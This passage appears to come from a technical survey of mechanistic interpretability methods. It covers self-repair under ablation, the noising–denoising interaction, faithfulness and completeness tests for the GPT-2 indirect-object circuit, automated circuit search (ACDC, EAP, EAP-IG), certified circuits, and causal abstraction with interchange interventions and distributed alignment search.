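A null result from noising or ablation is hard to interpret even with well-chosen prompts, because the rest of the model may compensate. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found were the first known case. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues similarly found that when they ablated a whole attention layer during factual recall, another layer changed its output to make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, so the ablation still had a visible effect, but one much smaller than the layer's own contribution.

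Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by about that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

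self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the model did better without the head. A researcher therefore cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a constant.

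Some of the compensation does not come from backup components at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length (the rescaling step left out of the earlier formula). Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer with nothing downstream,

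change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers), removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the expected loss disappears, although no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also affects the choice of replacement value, because setting an output to zero can make the residual stream vector much shorter. For one last-layer head in the small model Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been increasing it.

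In GPT-2 small, two heads that lower the correct name's logit also contribute to self-repair. When the three name mover heads are ablated, these two heads lower that logit less, and the logit difference partly recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to them.

Mueller describes a related problem that exists even when nothing else in the model changes in response to the ablation. Most causal tests in interpretability count something as a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. If two components are active at the same time and each is enough to produce the answer, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and the test misses both. Researchers could remove components together, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples to test, and larger models have many more heads.

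A second problem is that each step in a chain of causes can depend on the step before it without the last step depending on the first. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks, and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In a network, a search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can therefore drop the steps that explain how an important component gets its value.

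Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a very small model, as it continues a numbered list. An earlier analysis had found an SAE item in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but had not explained what activated it. When he measured effects on that item instead of on the final output, he found detectors for particular numbers in the first layer, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The drawback is a longer list of parts, some of which reflect quirks of the texts, such as items that respond to numbered citations.

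### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

The gates and the backup heads have something in common: what a component does depends on the state of the other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a preprint, put a number on this dependence. Write Y(rest, part) for the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on one prompt and the patched part takes its value from a run on the same prompt or the other one. The two kinds of patching then measure

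denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The interaction for component A is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND gate and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR gate. If the effects of the part and of the rest add up, the interaction is zero and both kinds of patching give the same number.

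In GPT-2 small, restoring a head and corrupting it often give different estimates of its effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of 1,000 indirect-object prompts with one containing three unrelated names. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, was −2.281. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects, so a paper that reports a head's "importance" needs to specify which one it measured.

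Conversely, denoising can miss heads that noising finds. Nine heads help detect that a name occurs twice, and their output is useful only if later heads can act on it. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranked only one that high.

Using very similar prompts reduces the disagreement. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 when the names were unrelated. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. But similar prompts can also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, noising would leave four of the nine heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with unrelated names. Choosing prompts that make the interaction small is therefore not always better.

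Interactions also make it risky to add up single-head results. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Zhang and Nanda found the reverse in GPT-2 XL, where restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together had up to 1.75 times the peak effect expected from summing the layers' individual effects.

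The evidence is mixed on whether a negative interaction marks a backup head. Four of Wang and colleagues' backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the regular name movers were present. Head 10.2 did act as a backup, although its interaction with the rest of the model was close to zero. Its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed. Finding this out required ablating the groups together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings in models as recent as Llama 3.1, but their interpretation of the interactions relies on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had already established the heads' roles.

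### Controls for a claim about one site

A patching effect at one place is more convincing if the same change at a comparable place does nothing. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a control to study how models state their confidence. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when it has to report it, or already has it by the line break, before the instruction appears.

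To find out, they took answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the starting vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The stated confidence fell to the lowest step. They then restored the clean activation at a single position and layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%).

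The next token is a good control because it is like the line break in almost every other way. It also comes after the answer, the corruption changed its activations by a similarly small amount, and probes could read confidence information from it. The difference in recovery is therefore hard to attribute to the general disturbance of patching, or to information being present but unused. The 24.3% figure deserves some caution because it comes from layer 25, where the effect peaked, and three quarters of the lost confidence did not return.

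A matched position cannot show what kind of information the activation carries, because the line break might encode the answer itself rather than a judgement of it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore swapped line-break activations between questions. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with the same confidence.

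When a researcher edits a direction instead of copying a whole activation, the corresponding control is a random direction of equal size. Elazar and colleagues used a similar control in amnesic probing when they removed random directions. Kumaran and colleagues also steered the model with a confidence direction, but did not include random directions. Pushing one way raised the stated confidence and pushing the other way lowered it, which general damage would not easily explain. A random control would still show how much of the shift any push of that size would cause.

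Their patching result holds on more than one metric. Restoring the line break also partly recovered the logit margin of the original rating over the other nine, and reduced the share of questions on which the first token of the rating changed. Because these measures agree, the result is less likely to come from a floor or threshold in one of them.

Patching in both directions made the largest difference to what Kumaran and colleagues could claim. In Gemma, restoring the line-break activation recovered the confidence ratings, and replacing it with an average partly disrupted them. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring the activation also recovered confidence, but replacing it with an average had no more effect than doing so at the next token. Probes found confidence information throughout the written reasoning, most strongly at its end, and Kumaran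 and colleagues suggest that the model can retrieve it from there. For Magistral, the evidence supports the claim that the line break can drive the stated confidence, but not that the model needs it.

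## Tests of whole circuits

Patching heads one at a time shows which heads affect an answer, but not whether those heads together are enough to produce it. To find out, researchers propose a circuit, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the model behaves as before. Later tests of this kind followed the approach Wang and colleagues used for their circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small.

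### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Path patching changes a head's contribution only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits that passes through no other head, instead of changing what every later component receives from it. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on until they had traced the answer back to the names in the prompt.

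The resulting circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Nine heads detect the repetition and signal where the first "John" is. Four S-Inhibition heads bring this signal to the last token, "to", where it makes the three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

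The other ten of the 26 heads fit this procedure less well. Two of them lower the correct name's logit. The other eight are backup heads, discovered when ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. These kept running in every test, and the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes how heads move names, given whatever the MLP layers contribute.

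### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

F(C) is the mean logit difference when only the circuit C runs normally and every other head takes its average value over prompts with three unrelated names. F(M) is the full model's mean logit difference, 3.56.

Faithfulness asks how close the two are. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains just one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness is meant to catch this, by requiring the circuit and the model to stay similar when the experimenter ablates the same heads K in both:

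incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the pathway that the circuit contains, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full model still produces the correct answer through the other pathway. The incompleteness score is therefore large.

A complete circuit must have a small score for every subset K of its heads. Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the score, they found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on this test than on any other. The high-scoring sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

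They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the two heads that lower the right name's logit, and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Random and whole-class ablations showed that it was less complete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

The minimality criterion tests whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. A head passes if removing it changes the score after the experimenter has ablated some other set of heads. The other heads are ablated first because a backup head may do nothing while the regular name movers are working. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This standard is easy to meet, since 1% is about 0.04 and the experimenter can choose a different set for each head to reveal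 its effect.

### Faithfulness as a ratio

Later work often measures faithfulness on a scale from the fully ablated model to the intact one:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, such as the mean logit difference, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports m(N) = 3.80 and m(∅) = 0.03 for the Mary and John task. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.30 would score 3.27/3.77 = 0.87. Dividing 3.30 by 3.80 gives the same figure because m(∅) is close to zero.

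The baseline matters more on the gender-bias task, where GPT-2 small continues prompts like "The nurse said that" and the metric is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus the logit of the other pronoun. The intact model scores 0.88 and the ablated model scores −3.22. A circuit that scored 0.20 would have a faithfulness of (0.20 + 3.22)/(0.88 + 3.22) = 0.83, although its score would be only 23% of the intact model's.

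Averaging over prompts can hide large errors. In this invented example, the fully ablated model scores 0 on every prompt:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 233% |
| 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −33% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 167% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

The circuit looks perfect on average, but it is far off on every prompt and gives the wrong name on one of them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports a similar but less extreme pattern in the indirect-object circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences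 before taking the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness test involves several other choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which token positions to ablate, and what values to substitute. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the test.

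| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use values from one unrelated-names prompt instead of an average | Lower (statistically significant for heads, not for connections) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more unrelated-names prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that list the repeated name first instead of second | Higher |

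The original test gave 87%, but some of the other combinations scored above 100% or below 0%. The most worrying result comes from ablating connections at specific token positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. The median score there was well over 100%. The circuit therefore gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did, so something outside the circuit must normally reduce that advantage.

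The effect can be even larger on other tasks. In Pythia-2.8B, a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays got 0% of answers right when the ablated parts took their values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Guessing among the three sports would have given 33%, but the borrowed values pushed the model towards the other athlete's sport. The original study was trying to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

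Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Setting heads to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test must also supply that information. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages over similar prompts keeps it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it matters only because it carries the position of each token. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but substituting values from another prompt preserves it, since positions are the same in every prompt. The correct circuit for the same program therefore includes the connection under zero ablation but not under substitution.

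### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is sufficient, but not whether the researcher has understood what each component does. If someone swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the S-Inhibition heads, the circuit would still score 87%. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the descriptions too. As Miller and colleagues explain it, the experimenter replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct:

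1. For each component in the circuit, state which property of the input its activation is supposed to carry.
2. Replace the activation with one from a randomly chosen input that has the same property, however different it is otherwise.
3. Replace the activations outside the circuit with ones from random inputs, since the hypothesis treats them as irrelevant.
4. Check whether the model's behaviour survives.

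For example, if a component is supposed to detect whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 14 with its activation on 8 should not hurt the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on one step of their circuit. They claimed that the heads that detect the repetition pass on the position of the first "John", not the name. If so, activations from "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" should work just as well, because the repeated name is again second in the list. Patching in activations from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the position signal instead had at least 88% of that effect. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the circuit at once, so an error in any of the descriptions can show up in the output.

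The main obstacle to causal scrubbing is the amount of computation it requires. A head's output may affect the answer through several paths, and the hypothesis may treat different information as relevant on each. Causal scrubbing therefore splits the model into separate paths from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments and described them as often intractable.

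A vague hypothesis also passes more easily than a precise one. The hypothesis that a head carries everything about the prompt allows no replacement of the head's activation, so the experimenter changes nothing and the model behaves normally. A pass is strong evidence only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements that could have broken the behaviour.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Later methods automatically search a model's connections, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491, for the important ones. Conmy and colleagues published the best-known method, ACDC, in 2023. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It ablates each connection in turn by replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection permanently if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. A higher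 threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

Testing every connection is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted one, and ∇L is the rate at which the loss (the negative of the metric) changes with v's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all connections.

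The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from z to z′. Suppose that z is 1, z′ is 0, and the loss stays flat as the activation falls from 1 to 0.5, then rises by 4 per unit as the activation falls from 0.5 to 0. Corrupting the connection raises the loss by 2, but EAP gives the connection a score of zero because the rate at z = 1 is zero.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the rates at several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. If the activation in the example is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 at five such points, the rates are −4, −4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −1.6, so the score is (0 − 1) × (−1.6) = 1.6, which is much closer to the true effect of 2.

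Researchers had often judged these methods by how much their circuits overlapped with ones found by hand. Hanna and colleagues instead tested whether the circuits worked. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the known indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for another task, completing a range of years, had a faithfulness of 51%.

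Overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness because it gives every component equal weight, even though a single missing connection can make a computation fail. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't show that one circuit works better on a second circuit's task than the second does on the first's. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their combined components, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The reference circuit may also be correct for only one kind of ablation, as the compiled program shows.

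EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks in the study. On the Mary and John task, however, both kinds of circuit leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, measured by logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

How a method turns its scores into a circuit also matters. Hanna and colleagues built circuits outwards from the logits, adding only connections that led into the existing circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a preprint from a single lab, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that taking the highest-scoring connections can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. In the larger models they tested, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

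### Faithfulness still has several definitions

Recent papers still measure faithfulness in different ways. *A Implies B* (2024, revised 2025) studies how Mistral and Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters solve short logic puzzles. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researchers replace the value of everything outside it with the value from a prompt that asks about a different variable. They then measure how far the logit difference moves from the original answer towards the other prompt's answer.

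Bayat Makou and colleagues also use values from a corrupted prompt, but they define faithfulness as the KL divergence between the full model's output p and the circuit's output q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and a lower score is better. KL divergence and logit difference can disagree sharply. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50 and "John" 0.02, while the circuit gives them 0.05 and 0.002. "Mary" is 25 times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the circuit matches the model perfectly on logit difference. But the circuit has moved most of the two names' probability to other tokens, and the KL divergence is at least 0.87. All 75 circuits in the preprint scored lower, between 0.21 and 0.71.

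Faithfulness scores also depend on the unit of ablation. Many studies leave a component fully intact if any of its connections belongs to the circuit, which lets information flow through connections that the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. *MIB* uses a score that combines faithfulness at several circuit sizes. A faithfulness of 0.9 in one paper therefore can't be compared with 0.9 in another unless the metric, the replacement values and the unit of ablation all match.

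### Circuits with guarantees

One response to this sensitivity is to look for circuits that pass whatever values the ablated parts take, within limits. In Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a circuit C is robust to patching on an input x if

‖f(x; C, α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α

Here f(x) is the full network's output, f(x; C, α) is the output of the circuit C when everything outside it is set to α, and δ is the largest error the researcher will accept. The test covers every α that the outside components can take on inputs from a chosen continuous region.

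There are infinitely many such values, so sampling cannot cover them all. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They join two copies of the network. One copy processes an arbitrary input from the region and supplies the values outside the circuit, while the other runs the circuit on x. The verifier then tries to prove that the error never exceeds δ. The search removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

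They compared this with searches that set the removed components to zero or to an average, in four small image-recognition networks. Only 38% to 58% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33% to 63% of the average-ablation circuits held up over the whole region. All of the certified circuits did, because their search accepts only circuits that do. The more informative result is that the certified circuits were about the same size as the others. In the network with the largest circuits, they contained 66 filters on average, compared with 65 for zero ablation and 64 for average ablation.

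For that network, the certified search took about 90 minutes, while the ordinary searches took a fraction of a second. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody has produced such a guarantee for a circuit in a large language model. The guarantee also depends on the chosen region and δ.

Hadad and colleagues also clarify what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a network combines three components by XOR, where the first outputs x₂ and the other two both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one component makes the result wrong, but removing both components that output x₁ leaves it correct. A search that removes components one at a time can therefore stop at a circuit much larger than necessary.

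They prove that removing components one at a time avoids this problem if adding components to a circuit that passes the faithfulness test can never make it fail. They also prove that their robustness test has this property under certain conditions, but ordinary faithfulness does not have it. For example, the simpler indirect-object circuit was within 0.1 of the full model, and adding the rest of the 26 heads increased the gap to 0.46.

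### Different circuits with the same function

Searches often return different circuits for the same task, including when a researcher repeats them on new data. The model may have several mechanisms for the task, or the circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They divided the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

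In every model, circuits from the same band were slightly more similar than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The circuits also differed in size, and in the four larger models they were larger for rarer words.

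The functional tests suggested the opposite. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Connections that appeared in only one condition achieved 0% accuracy by themselves. When the researchers added these connections to a core shared by all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions improved by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the condition where the connections were found. Connections found only with rare words therefore helped the model copy common words almost as much as rare ones.

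These tests might not have been able to detect two mechanisms even if they existed. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those models the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

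But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The preprint attributes this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. That explanation fits the subject–verb results, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and did not transfer better. The tests also covered only connections between components, so they would not detect whether a model used the same heads differently for rare and common words.

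Méloux and colleagues showed in toy networks that many circuits can fit the same behaviour, and the Pythia results extend this finding to small language models. The Pythia results are also somewhat reassuring, because the circuits for the copying task shared a working core. Extracting several circuits and keeping the connections that recur in most of them gives a researcher better grounds for a claim about the mechanism than extracting a single circuit.

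### What a faithful circuit supports

The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the mean logit difference on prompts from 15 templates when every other head was set to its average over prompts with unrelated names. This result justifies studying those heads in place of all 144 for that task. It does not establish that the model uses no other heads, which is a question about completeness, or that the heads do what their names suggest, which requires experiments on each step.

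It also provides little evidence about other prompts. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model by repeating both names. For example, they added a short sentence about Mary after the opening, so that "Mary" and "John" each occurred twice before the model had to answer. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure fell to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The successful prediction is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition. But the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in these prompts, a behavior the original analysis had not covered. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically even on some harmless inputs.

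To test whether the model needs a circuit, which faithfulness does not show, an experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. For the 75 copying-task circuits, removing the circuit's connections reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Such results may be unusual. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits, as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Passing both tests does not make a circuit unique, since the copying circuits passed but often shared fewer than half of their connections.

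## Tests that match a network to an algorithm

Researchers usually describe in words what each part of a circuit does, and a faithfulness score does not test that description. To test it more directly, a researcher writes it as a short algorithm for the task, proposes where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing the network there has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. If the effects always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model that correctly predicts the effects of these interventions.

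### One swap by hand

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then the third. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b

answer = S + c

An algorithm that started with b + c would give the same answers, so ordinary inputs cannot distinguish the two algorithms. An interchange intervention can distinguish them by using activation patching to test whether an activation plays the role of a named variable.

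The researcher picks a base input, say 1, 2, 3, and a source input, say 4, 7, 9. In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 11 for the source. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives 11 + 3 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on the source, saves the activation that supposedly holds S, and copies it into the run on the base. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 14, which isn't the correct answer for either input.

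If the network still answers 6, the copied activation made no difference. An answer of 20, the source's total, suggests that the activation carries c as well as a and b, or already contains the finished answer. An answer of 9 (4 + 2 + 3) suggests that it carries only a, and an answer of 11 (1 + 7 + 3) suggests that it carries only b.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network answers as the algorithm predicts. Here are four swaps in an invented network:

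| Base | Source | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 7, 9 | 11 + 3 = 14 | 14 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 6 | 8, 1, 4 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 15 | Yes |
| 5, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 7, 6, 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 14 | No |

The IIA is 75%, but the third pair tests nothing because S is 6 in both inputs. The network would have matched even if the researcher had copied an irrelevant activation. Without that pair, the IIA is 67%. The problem is worse when the only possible answers are true and false. If half of the swaps should change the answer, a network that ignores every swap still scores 50%.

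The general definition needs two translations. One, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network's run under i) = algorithm's run under ω(i)

for every intervention that ω covers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It receives four binary inputs and checks whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute

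max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are zero when x₁ and x₂ are equal, and one of them is 1 otherwise. The variable "the left pair is equal" therefore corresponds to the two neurons together, and τ maps them to true when they have the same value. A swap has to copy both neurons. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1 in the source, the first neuron is zero, as it would be for an equal pair, so copying it alone would not transfer the fact that the source pair is unequal.

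### Distributed alignment search

Researchers don't know in advance where a trained network represents a variable, which may be spread over many neurons that also represent other things. Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns where to look for the variable, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024, after a 2023 preprint).

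Suppose that the adding network has a layer with two neurons, which hold

h₁ = S + 2c and h₂ = 2S − c

and that the next layer computes the answer as (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals S + c. For the base 1, 2, 3 the activation is (9, 3), and for the source 4, 7, 9 it is (29, 13). The algorithm predicts 14 after a swap of S. Copying the first neuron gives 18, copying the second gives 8, and copying both gives 20. No choice of neurons works, although S is there.

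It becomes visible along different axes, because h₁ + 2h₂ equals 5S and 2h₁ − h₂ equals 5c. If the experimenter swaps only the first combination and converts back to neurons, the activation becomes (17, 19), and the network outputs (51 + 19)/5 = 14.

DAS finds such axes by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates the axes (and may flip them) without stretching anything. It turns an activation h into z = Wh.
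3. Run the network on a base and a source, and compute z for both.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's z with those of the source.
5. Rotate back with the inverse of W, put the result into the base run, and let the network finish.
6. Compare the network's output with the answer y that the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust W to make that answer more likely.

Step 6 minimises the loss

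L = −Σ log p(y | base, swap)

where the sum covers all training pairs. If the network gives 14 a probability of 0.5 after the swap, that pair adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. When training ends, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs.

The training target in DAS is the algorithm's answer, so training favours any subspace that produces it, including one that works by a route the network does not normally use. The next section discusses this problem.

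The first large application was to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu and colleagues (2023) used Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many dimensions to swap. The model's task was to answer whether a price lay between two bounds. The algorithm they settled on has two true-or-false variables, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper. Suppose the base input has a price of 5 and bounds of 3 and 8, and the source input has a price of 2 and the same bounds. Swapping the lower-bound variable should change the base's answer from yes to no.

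The study showed that researchers could run such tests on Alpaca, a model people used at the time, though it is small and old by today's standards. The tests could only compare algorithms that someone had thought of. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues proposed a few candidates by hand, and that there is still no systematic way to choose which ones to test.

### What happens if any map is allowed

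A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit, and more flexible maps would be useful if networks encode some information in curved or otherwise non-linear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that dropping the limit altogether makes the test worthless. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it, some map gives a perfect match. The theorem makes five assumptions:

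- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, since one can list all finite strings.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable a place and leave at least one neuron spare in every layer.
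- The network solves the task.

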